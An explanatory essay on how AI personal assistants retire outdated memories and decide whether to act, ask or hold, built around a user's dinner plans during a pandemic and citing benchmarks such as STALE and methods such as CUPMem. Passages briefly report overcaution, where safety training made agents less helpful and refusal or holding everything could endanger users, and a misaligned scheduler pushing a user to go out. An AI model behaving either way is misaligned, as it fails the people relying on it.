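An assistant can tell from a clock that a date has passed, but not what happened on it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who plans a July trip to Singapore. Once the trip is over, the system rewrites its note as "You went to Singapore in July 2026." This stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who is back home. But if the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the new memory would be false. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would solve the same problem without that risk.

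The program should therefore record the outcome separately from the date, and mark it as unknown until there is evidence. For a dinner, the evidence could be a cancellation email, a card payment at the restaurant or a message from Alice. Su and colleagues didn't test whether telling a model that the outcome is unknown stops it from implying that the event happened. It seems likely to help, but a developer should check.

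Suppose Alice's assistant did reserve a table for Friday 13 March and paid a deposit. It also saved a reminder for her to leave at 6:30 and bring a book Bob had lent her. On Thursday the city closed its restaurants. Alice stopped using the assistant, and it made no further bookings during the lockdown. She comes back on Friday 29 May, eleven weeks after the planned dinner, and asks, "What do I need to do this evening?"

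An assistant that ignored the gap would match the Friday dinner to today, also a Friday, and tell her to leave at 6:30 with the book. If the restaurant had reopened, she might go and wait for Bob, who wouldn't be expecting her. The program can compare each stored item's date with the current date before the model answers.

| Stored item | What the program compares | What it tells the model |
|---|---|---|
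| Dinner with Bob, 13 March | The dinner's end time with the current time | The date has passed. The outcome is unknown. |
| Reminder to leave at 6:30 with the book | The date of the dinner it belongs to | This was for a dinner whose date has passed. |
| Restaurant's confirmation that it will open, 9 March | Its age with the same-day limit for bookings | This is 81 days old. Check again before relying on it. |
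| Instruction to book dinner every second Friday | The schedule with the current date | The next dinner would be on 5 June. Nothing is booked. |

The assistant can now answer that it has nothing planned for this evening. It can also say it has no record of what happened to the dinner on 13 March and offer to look into the deposit. It should still help with the evening if Alice wants that. Su and colleagues' judge rejected six answers that correctly dropped the old appointment but asked which event the user meant instead of suggesting anything for the evening.

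The lockdown makes it very unlikely that Alice and Bob ate at the restaurant, but they may have cooked at home or talked by video. If the assistant recorded that the dinner went ahead, it might never ask for the deposit back. If it recorded the evening as cancelled, it might later tell Alice that she hasn't seen Bob since February. The assistant should keep the old entry, because Alice may need the date of the booking to claim a refund.

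Five more dinner dates passed during the lockdown, from 27 March to 22 May. The program should treat each as a separate occasion whose date has passed, but the assistant can mention them together, if at all. The standing instruction has no end date, so it doesn't expire. The dinner on 5 June is still in the future, but comparing dates can't show whether restaurants will be open by then or whether Bob has moved to another city.

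## Retiring memories and plans that a new fact has made invalid

The city closed its restaurants on Thursday 12 March, the day before Alice's dinner, so comparing dates would not have shown that the dinner had become impossible. Suppose Alice is still using the assistant that week and its lookup finds the closure on Thursday evening. The assistant now has a correct new fact, "indoor dining is closed", and several plans that it saved while restaurants were open: a table for Friday, a taxi to the restaurant, and a courier who will bring Bob's birthday present to the table. None of these entries records whether restaurants are open, so unless something connects them to the closure, the taxi will still arrive on Friday at 6:30.

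### Why no list of conditions is complete

An assistant could save each plan with the conditions it needs, such as "valid only if the restaurant is open", but that list would never be complete. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are intact and fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. For Alice's dinner, the list might start with an open restaurant and a healthy Bob and go on to curfews, burst pipes and gas leaks, and an assistant could not check every possible condition before booking.

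McCarthy proposed that a program should assume that nothing prevents an action unless it has a reason to think otherwise. Standing assumptions work the same way. When the program finds such a reason, it has to withdraw the assumption and any conclusions based on it.

Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, is a method for retiring beliefs that a new fact has made invalid. As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PACMI*, the program records a justification for each belief, meaning the other beliefs that support it. When a justification fails, the program relabels the beliefs that rested on it from "in" to "out". A belief with a second, independent justification stays in. If Alice took Friday afternoon off both for the dinner and for a dentist's appointment, the closure doesn't affect her afternoon off. When restaurants reopen, the program can change a belief's label back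 to "in" without anyone entering the belief again.

Doyle's method needs explicit links between beliefs, but an assistant's memory is mostly sentences. Alice may say "Get me a taxi for 6:30 on Friday" without adding that it's for the dinner. A language model then has to infer the link, either when it saves the plan or when news of the closure arrives.

### Testing whether models notice

*STALE*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests this kind of inference in 400 scenarios. Each scenario contains two statements by a user within a history of 50 conversations totaling about 150,000 tokens. The later statement invalidates the earlier one, but the user never says so.

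In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, which *STALE* calls a co-referential conflict. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half contain propagated conflicts, where the new statement changes one attribute and that change affects another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg playing basketball some months later and says nothing about cycling. The effect of the restaurant closure on Alice's taxi is also a propagated conflict.

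Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in all. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes that it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary request that mentions neither the bike nor the leg, such as one for a week's commuting plan. To pass this one, the model has to act on the new situation without being reminded of it.

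The table gives the percentage of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, posted by icedreamc.

| System | Same attribute: recognizes | Resists | Acts | Propagated: recognizes | Resists | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
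| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a memory system, at 55.2%. When both statements concerned the same attribute, it recognized 92% of the outdated facts but resisted only 30% of the questions that presupposed them. This is a serious weakness for an assistant, because people who have forgotten about a change ask such questions. If Alice asks, "Since I'm eating out on Friday, can you find a florist near the restaurant?", the assistant may name a florist without pointing out that her Friday plans have changed.

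An AI judge scored the answers. It agreed with people on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and it mostly erred by rejecting good answers, so the true scores may be slightly higher. Some scenarios are debatable. In one, the user finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and this is treated as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have been on holiday. Each scenario contains a single change, whereas a pandemic brings many at once.

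### Old memories that still decide the answer

Failure to retrieve the new statement explains only some of the wrong answers. *STALE* examined LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in its tests. For ordinary requests, the 20 memories LightMem retrieved included the new statement in 67.8% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 78.6% of those. For questions that presupposed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new statement in 77.5% of cases and answered wrongly in 99% of those.

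The problem began when LightMem stored the new statement. It compared the statement with the three most relevant existing entries, which included the old statement 60.5% of the time. But it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so the old and new statements both stayed in memory. Questions that presuppose the old fact also resemble the old entry, which ranked first for 84.5% of them. In one scenario, a user had moved from a damp coast to a desert. LightMem retrieved memories of both places and recommended sealing the windows against moisture.

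An outdated entry can cause errors even when the model also sees the correction. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements for each of 74 questions and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the newest fact appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The new facts were invented and the old ones often matched common knowledge, which may have made the old ones harder to reject. Still, the result suggests that an assistant should remove an outdated entry from what the model reads rather than just add a correction.

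Retiring an outdated memory is easy when the user states the new value. *TEPA* (2026) reports that on simple updates, replacing the old value scored 89%, the same as a more elaborate system for revoking memories, while adding the new value to the end of the list scored 58%. But replacement works only when the old memory and the new fact are about the same thing. "Indoor dining is closed" can replace "indoor dining is open", but it can't replace "taxi at 6:30", even if the closure means the user no longer needs the taxi.

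### CUPMem, step by step

CUPMem, a prototype by the same researchers as *STALE*, determines what happens to old memories when a new fact arrives, so that the model doesn't have to sort them out while answering a question. Its store divides a user's life into ten areas, such as health and mobility, or routine and transport, each with slots for particular facts. Some slots, such as the user's current home, normally hold one value, and others can hold several. With the broken leg, it would work roughly as follows.

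1. A language model extracts "has a broken leg" from the conversation and files it under health. It leaves out remarks that don't affect the user's current situation.
2. The system compares the new fact with what is already in that slot. It can add the fact, refine or replace an existing entry, or do nothing.
3. It searches for older memories that the change might affect. It looks first in the area of the new fact, then in other areas that the model expects the change to reach, such as transport. It also takes a limited number of entries from the rest of the memory, in case the model overlooked an area.
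4. A model judges each of these older memories and chooses keep, stale, replace or unknown. "Unknown" is for cases where the old value is unsafe but nothing shows what has taken its place. The broken leg rules out cycling, for example, but doesn't show whether the user now takes the bus. Stale memories go into an archive.
5. When a question arrives, the system works out what it presupposes and compares that with the labels. The answer can use only active memories as current facts. Stale ones serve as history, and an "unknown" label stops the model from falling back on the old value.

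CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Averaged over the two kinds of conflict, recognition rose from 20% to 90% and resistance to false premises from 0% to 77%. The score for acting on the new situation rose only from 6% to 38%, well below the 63% that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached without a memory system. So a model with correct memories can still write a wrong plan if it fails to work out what the new fact implies.

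Part of the shortfall may be due to GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran CUPMem with the newer Qwen3.5-122B on some of the propagated conflicts, and it acted correctly in 75% of them. *TRACE* changed the test format, so the comparison is rough.

A developer who wants to use CUPMem in a pandemic would have to add an area for the world around the user, with slots for local rules, health advice, transport and services. Its ten existing areas describe the user, and none covers public rules or whether businesses are open. A business closure might end up under "environmental condition", which would be a poor starting point for finding the memories it affects.

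### Following the links between memories

PACMI is closer to Doyle's method, because it stores links between memories and follows them when something changes. In one example, an agent has a record about Hotel X, a claim that rests on the record, and a decision that uses the claim. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on 10 January. PACMI labels the old record "superseded". It follows a "supports" link to the claim, which becomes "needs verification", and a "used by" link to the decision, which becomes "historical only". A memory with similar wording but no link to the record stays "active". A search for similar wording alone might have retired it by mistake.

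Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions, and it answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Following links accounted for less than half of this gain. When the researchers turned that step off, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.057). When they removed the check for outdated premises, errors on the 100 questions that contained one rose from 3 to 50. Each case had only six old memories, and the model usually received the new fact alongside the affected ones, so it could often work out the consequences without links. Links might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries, which this study did not test.

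A bigger limitation is that the benchmark supplied the links, so PACMI's results don't show whether an assistant could discover for itself that the taxi depends on the dinner.

The same tests also give a good reason not to overwrite old memories. A model that rewrote them in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. For Alice's booking, the assistant should therefore change the memory's label and leave its text unchanged.

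Retiring everything that depends on a corrected fact would discard too much. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that drew yes-or-no conclusions from 24 facts, six of which were wrong at first. After a correction, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on the corrected fact needed repair. The others often had enough support left. For example, if a conclusion requires either A or B, and both were thought true, it still holds when A turns out to be false.

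The researchers asked a language model to record, for each conclusion, only the memories that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from a corrected fact reached about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but at least 95% of those that needed repair. Following the same number of randomly selected links reached about two-thirds of the conclusions that needed repair.

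A stricter rule would link a fact to a conclusion only if the conclusion would change without it. This rule fails when more conditions hold than the plan needs. Suppose a plan needs any two of four conditions and three of them hold. Removing any one of the three changes nothing, so the strict rule records no links, and the plan stays in memory even after two of the three fail. In a pandemic, several conditions can fail in the same week. When the assistant rechecks a plan, it should therefore check every condition it knows of, including those with no recorded link. Chae and colleagues had simple logical rules for every conclusion, which an assistant's plans rarely have, so their percentages may not apply to assistants.

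Links are also useless unless they are followed. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes agents that could look up the source of each memory but could make only a limited number of checks. They often relied on an outdated constraint without opening the record showing that it had been withdrawn. The program that runs the assistant should therefore follow the links automatically whenever a fact changes.

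### Checking a draft against what has changed

Another approach is to check the assistant's answer before the user sees it. One way is to verify each claim in the draft, but Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that this misses many errors. For example, a weekend plan full of Seattle parks depends on the user living in Seattle, even if no sentence says so. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts claim by claim, it caught the outdated assumption every time the user's question had presupposed it, but only 38% of the time for ordinary requests.

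Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the opposite direction, starting from the facts about the user that have changed and checking whether the draft fits each of them. For Alice, it would check whether a plan for Friday still works now that indoor dining is closed, which could identify the taxi as a problem even if the plan never mentions dinner. A language model proposes each change and quotes the old and new statements. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations are in the memory and that the new one is later. But the code can't judge meaning, so it approved all 290 test cases in which the later statement did not replace the earlier one.

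With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, StateAuditor raised the score on *STALE* from 39.5% to 73.6%. On the ordinary requests, where CUPMem had been weakest, it scored 80.5% for conflicts about the same attribute and 75.5% for propagated conflicts. When nothing had changed, the full version still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of these answers and still scored 72.3% on *STALE*. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor did not significantly improve the score.

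These scores are hard to compare with those in the table. Sonnet 5 received short excerpts, which contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro received the whole history. Xiong and colleagues changed the test more. They turned the propagated conflicts into episodes in which an agent leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plans, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 70% on these with a simple baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and larger model, averaged only 46% on propagated conflicts in the original format, so the higher score probably reflects an easier presentation and isn't evidence that models have improved.

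Their system, TRACE, is useful for a user who comes back after a long break, as Alice did in May. It compares each stored item with what has happened since. Restoring everything the assistant remembered would bring back the cancelled plans, and starting with an empty memory would lose Bob's phone number. In one set of tests, TRACE kept 93 to 98% of the valid information and rejected at least 98% of the invalid information. It brought no consistent benefit when the updates were explicit.

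### What the closure changes for Alice

On Thursday evening, the assistant can trace the consequences of the closure by listing what each plan depends on. An indented item depends on the one above it.

- Indoor dining is open (false since Thursday)
  - Table for two on Friday at 7 pm
    - Taxi to the restaurant at 6:30
    - Courier delivery of Bob's present to the restaurant
  - Instruction to book dinner every second Friday
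- Bob's birthday is on Friday (still true)
  - Present for Bob

Alice has also told the assistant that she prefers eating out to ordering in. This preference is one of the reasons for the booking and doesn't depend on it, so retiring the booking leaves the preference unchanged.

The assistant can then label each item as retired, suspended or kept. It stops treating a retired item as current but leaves it on record. It stops relying on a suspended item until someone has checked or changed it, and goes on using a kept item as before.

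| Stored item | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant's confirmation that it will open on Friday | Retire | The city's order is newer and overrides it. |
| Table on Friday | Retire | It can't go ahead without indoor dining. The record is still needed for the deposit. |
| Taxi at 6:30 | Suspend | The destination is closed, but Alice may want to see Bob somewhere else. |
| Present for Bob | Keep | It depends on his birthday, which hasn't changed. |
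| Delivery of the present to the restaurant | Suspend | Alice still wants Bob to have it, but it needs a new address. |
| Preference for eating out | Keep | The closure doesn't change what she likes. |
| Instruction to book every second Friday | Suspend | It may apply again later, so it needs a review date. |
| Takeaway from the same restaurant on Sunday | Keep, after a check | It needs an open kitchen, not an open dining room. |

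The assistant keeps Alice's preference for the curry, but that preference describes what she likes in ordinary times, so it isn't a reason to look for a restaurant in the next town that is still open. Shah and colleagues' misaligned scheduler made roughly this mistake when it used her fondness for the curry as an argument for going out.

The labels change only the assistant's memory. The taxi company still has the order and will send the car unless someone cancels. Whether the assistant should cancel the order or ask Alice first is a separate decision.

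The assistant can record many of these links without extra work. If it ordered the taxi while arranging the dinner, the program can save the link between them then. If Alice ordered the taxi separately, a model can usually infer the link from the time and the address. As a safeguard, the program could also compare every important new fact with all of Alice's plans for the next few weeks, linked or not. Most people have few enough upcoming plans that this would take little compute. No one has tested this combination, but it would not depend on a complete set of links, which the qualification problem makes impossible.

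The assistant should also look for the cause of a new fact. The city closed its restaurants because of the outbreak, which affects plans unrelated to dining too. If Alice is due to visit her grandmother in a care home on Saturday, the assistant can link that visit to "a dangerous infection is spreading in the city" but not to "indoor dining is closed". The cause also matters when the closure ends. If the order lapses in May while the health authority still advises people to avoid crowded rooms, the instruction to book dinner should stay suspended, because only one of its two conditions has been restored.

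## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold

On Monday, Alice's assistant finds that restaurants may open on Friday and that the health authority advises against crowded indoor places. It can't look up how cautious Alice and Bob are. It can act by booking the table, ask Alice first, or hold, which means postponing the booking and telling her. Acting may expose Alice and Bob to an infection, asking may interrupt Alice unnecessarily, and holding may make her miss a dinner that would have been fine.

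One way to choose is to compare the expected losses. Let *q* be the chance that conditions make the booking harmful. Suppose the loss is 200 for a harmful dinner, 2 for an interruption and 20 for a needlessly missed dinner. The figures are illustrative, and only their ratios affect the choice.

- Acting costs 200*q*, because the harm occurs with probability *q*.
- Asking costs 2, provided that Alice replies in time and gives the right answer.
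- Holding costs 20(1 − *q*), because it wastes an evening only if the dinner would have been fine.

The assistant should book without asking when *q* is below 1%, because 200*q* is then less than 2 and acting has the lowest expected loss. It should ask when *q* is between 1% and 90%, and hold when *q* is above 90%, because 20(1 − *q*) is then less than 2.

An assistant that chose this way would rarely bother Alice. If *q* is 0.5% in an ordinary week, asking before each of the 26 dinners in a year would cost 52, while booking them all without asking would cost 26. The new health advice plausibly raises *q* well above 1%, so on Monday the assistant should ask.

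Asking costs 2 only if Alice thinks about the question, but people who receive many such requests tend to approve them by habit. If she approves half of the harmful bookings, asking costs 2 + 100*q*.

| Chance of harm, *q* | Act | Hold | Ask a careful user | Ask a user who approves half of harmful bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 19.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 19 | 2 | 7 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 52 |
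| 95% | 190 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

Asking is now the best choice only when the chance of harm is between 2% and 15%. At a 50% chance of harm, the expected loss from asking is five times that from holding. If Alice approved more than 89% of harmful bookings, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant should act when the chance of harm is below 9% and hold when it is above. A developer who finds that users approve almost everything should therefore make the assistant hold more often.

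### The reject option and LookOut

The comparison between acting and asking goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gave the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of labeling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two labels. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and *c* for a rejection, the system should choose a label only when the label's probability of being correct is above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, that probability must be above 80%.

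It doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the threshold. Similarly, on Monday Alice's assistant doesn't have to work out whether *q* is 10% or 40%, because it should ask a careful user in either case.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that can pass a decision to a person. The agent should act only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). For Alice this is 1 − 2/200, or 99%, which is equivalent to the 1% threshold for the chance of being wrong.

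Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejection, but the person who takes over can also make mistakes. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds that person's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the user approves half of the harmful bookings, the agent should therefore ask when 200*q* is more than 100*q* + 2.

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, compared all three choices for a personal assistant. His system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and drafted an appointment. Horvitz calculated the expected utility of an action A, given a probability *p* that the user has the goal G, as

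EU(A) = *p* × u(A, G) + (1 − *p*) × u(A, not G)

Each option is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the thresholds lie where the highest lines cross. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so LookOut should be surer before it acts. Someone in a hurry loses more if LookOut does nothing, so it can act on weaker evidence. Users could also set the penalties or the thresholds themselves. If Alice had a lung disease and set the penalty for a harmful dinner at 2,000, her assistant should ask when *p* is 0.1% or higher.

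Doing nothing was a fairly safe fallback for LookOut, because the user was at the computer and could open the calendar by hand. But Alice has stopped thinking about her dinners, so if the assistant holds, it has to tell her. Otherwise she may turn up at a restaurant where she has no table.

Another of Horvitz's 12 principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Alice's assistant could likewise check which restaurants have free tables on Friday without reserving one.

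### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Without asking, Alice's assistant should choose whichever of acting and holding has the lower expected loss. A reliable answer avoids that loss, which is greatest, at about 18, when *q*, the probability that the booking is harmful, is 9%. At 50%, where the assistant is least sure whether the booking is harmful, an answer avoids a loss of only 10, because holding is already a reasonable choice. An assistant that asks whenever it is most uncertain will therefore sometimes ask questions that are less useful than others it could have asked.

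*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a method for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, updates the probabilities and works out how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks the best question if this gain outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

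The method depends on which possibilities the model lists. If they all concern cuisine and price, a question about infection appears to have no value, and the model won't ask it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision in its tests into an optimization problem, so that a solver, rather than the model, can calculate exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best decision. Nobody can do this for Alice's dinner, but a developer could use such problems to test whether an assistant tends to ask about the facts that matter.

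Interruptions also vary in how much they burden the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many times an agent can interrupt the user during each task, so a trivial question can use up an interruption that an important one needs. If Alice has answered five questions about restaurants by Tuesday, a sixth will bother her more than the first did.

### Reversible steps, deadlines and harm to others

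The cost of 200 comes from going to the dinner, which is still four days away. Suppose that Alice can cancel the table until Thursday night at a cost of 3, and that the assistant will check conditions again before then. Booking now has an expected cost of 3*q*, which is less than the cost of asking for any *q* up to 67%. But if the assistant misses the second check one time in 20, the expected cost rises to about 13*q*, and the limit drops to 16%. The program should therefore schedule the second check when it makes the booking.

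The assistant can also wait instead of asking. If there is a 10% chance that the restaurant fills up by Wednesday, the expected loss from waiting is 2(1 − *q*). If there is a probability *s* that news settles the matter by then, waiting saves an average of 2*s* by making the question unnecessary. Waiting is therefore better than asking now when *s* is greater than 1 − *q*. With *q* at 30%, the chance of decisive news would have to be more than 70%, which is a lot to expect in the first week of an outbreak. If the chance of losing the table were only 1%, anything above a 7% chance of decisive news would be enough.

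Suppose Alice says on Monday that she still wants to go. When the city closes its restaurants on Thursday, the assistant has to decide what to do about the active taxi and courier orders. A wasted taxi trip is a loss of 15, asking Alice is a loss of 2, and rebooking is a loss of 3 if she turns out to need a taxi to visit Bob's home. If the taxi is 80% likely to be useless, the expected loss is 12 from leaving the order in place, 2 from asking and 0.6 from cancelling, so the assistant should cancel it and tell her. But if taxis were so scarce that losing this one would be a loss of 50, the expected loss from cancelling would be 10, and the assistant should ask. It can pause the courier in either case, since a delay does less harm than leaving a present outside a closed restaurant.

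Alice's approval isn't enough on its own when a booking can harm other people. Suppose that a harmful dinner does another 300 units of harm to Bob, the restaurant's staff and their families, and that Alice knowingly accepts the risk to herself in three out of ten harmful cases. Even if her own harm in those cases no longer counts, asking has an expected loss of 2 + 90*q*, and it is the best choice only when *q* is between about 0.5% and 16%. The assistant can ask Bob as well, but it can't ask everyone an infected diner might meet. For those people, it should treat public health rules as limits that Alice can't waive.

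Holding can also be the most dangerous choice. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) discusses a test in which a user asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Refusing could be one of the least safe responses. A personal assistant that orders Alice's insulin every month faces a milder version, and it would put her in danger if it responded to the outbreak by holding everything. Suppose we assign a loss of 30 to an unnecessary order and 2,000 to a missed one. If the assistant can't reach her, it should place the order unless it is at least 98.5% sure that the order is wrong.

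### How models make the choice

Language models differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as predicting whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking. The prompt usually included a statistical estimate of how often a prediction would be right. They then calculated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it was equally likely to act or to ask. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, though both models come from the same company. With a threshold of 53%, Alice's assistant would usually book even if *q* were 40%, at an expected cost of 80.

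Without the statistical estimate, the models had to judge their own accuracy, and they overestimated it in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. A small error can matter a lot when the threshold is high. If Alice's assistant overestimates its chance of being right by three percentage points, it will book whenever *q* is below 4%. When *q* is 3%, booking costs 6 on average, while asking costs 2.

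Some models chose better when the prompt stated how bad an error was compared with asking. When an error was four times as bad, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without this information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62% to 79%, but only with both the information and longer reasoning. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell to about 84% without the statistical estimate, because it made up a figure instead.

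This suggests that models can learn to compare costs but need someone to supply a reliable probability. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly finds that models can reason about the best choice when given explicit probabilities. A developer could leave the comparison to ordinary code, which does it perfectly, and focus on estimating *q*.

Agents may also act before they look for a probability. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models on 144 simulated tasks, many of which left out information the agent needed. All 19 typically acted at the first opportunity instead of trying to find out more. Further training made four of them safer but less helpful, even when it rewarded both qualities. Gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options usually earned a perfect score for safety and a high one for helpfulness, but the training didn't lead the models to this strategy.

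### Agents that asked too late

An obvious source for *q* is the assistant's own uncertainty. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using the video game CoinRun. As in the earlier example of the moved coin, the agent had learned to run to the far right of the level instead of to the coin.

The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which had trained with the coin in different places. They tried five ways to measure the first agent's uncertainty about its next move, such as the probability of its most likely action. When uncertainty passed a threshold, the second agent chose the move. With each method, the agent reached the coin more often than it did without help.

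But the agent mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, which was the difference from training. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because it brought help earlier. A detector that looked for unusual observations did about as well as random asking.

To find out why, the researchers trained two further systems to decide when to ask, this time using the test levels. One received the game's image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the image. It asked less often when the coin was in view (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and it tended to ask near ledges. The agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all, because running to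 the right had always been enough.

Later work found the same difficulty in other games and in simulated robots. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask across 19 environments. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Among systems trained on the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 environments than those that saw only the agent's internal state.

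These were small agents, and today's language models do represent pandemics, so the results apply to Alice's assistant only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because a model can be sure of its next step for reasons unrelated to the change. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model can't tell which answer is right, from novelty, where the input is unlike anything in its training. Alice's assistant might face ambiguity about whether she would prefer Thai or Italian food, yet be quite sure that she wants to eat out, even though the pandemic is new to it. It would then ask her which food she wants, but not whether she still wants to eat out.

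An estimate of *q* should therefore start from evidence outside the model's own confidence, such as health advice, closures, or a statistical alarm that has led to a fresh lookup. A developer can assign rough ranges, for example "above 1%" when officials advise against an activity and "above 90%" when the activity is banned. These ranges are judgments, but they are enough to choose between acting, asking and holding.

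The success of random asking also suggests a safeguard. A provider whose users make 2,000 bookings a week could ask about a random 5% of them, or 100 bookings, at a total cost of 200, the same as one harmful booking. If 30 of the 100 users said they no longer wanted to go, the provider could estimate that about 30% of the week's bookings were unwanted, without relying on what the model had noticed. No one appears to have tested this in a personal assistant.

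### Keeping several possible goals

Another approach is for the assistant to check whether different plausible goals would lead to different plans. A developer could train several models, or have one model keep several candidate goals that all fit Alice's past behavior. "Book a restaurant", "arrange time with Bob" and "arrange what Alice would enjoy" all led to the same restaurant booking in ordinary weeks, but they lead to different plans in a pandemic. When the plans differ, the assistant defers to Alice.

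As before, if the candidate goals that make the booking a mistake have a combined weight *w*, booking has an expected loss of 200*w*. Even a 5% weight on such a goal would justify a question. This could help against a misaligned scheduler, because the assistant never settles on the restaurant as its only goal.

The method works only if the candidate goals really differ. Models trained on the same bookings may all learn to seek restaurants, as several CoinRun agents might all ignore the coin. But if the candidates include every goal that fits a year of dinners, almost any plan will be good under some and bad under others, and the assistant will ask constantly. The developer therefore has to decide which goals are plausible, which brings back some of the guesswork the method was supposed to avoid.

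Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to goals that a designer has written down. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environments, not as a complete goal for every environment. It then considers all the rewards that would have made the designer's choice sensible there. In their example, a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt but doesn't mention lava, because the training environments had none. When the agent meets lava, it doesn't know whether lava is harmless or terrible, so it plans cautiously and goes around.

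For Alice's assistant, infection plays the same role as the lava. A reward of one point per accepted booking made sense when there was no infection to avoid, so it doesn't reflect how bad an infection would be. But the assistant must already have some way to describe infection, and it needs a sensible rule for caution, because if it avoided everything new, it would also reject a video call with Bob. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that in this line of work the agent doesn't ask for help, and there is no mathematical limit on how much worse it can do than a good policy.

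### Guarantees for agents that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied when such a limit is possible. In their model, an agent makes a long series of decisions, each with some chance of irreparable harm. It can choose for itself or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent has to avoid catastrophe every time, so the chances of staying safe multiply. If each decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them is about 37%.

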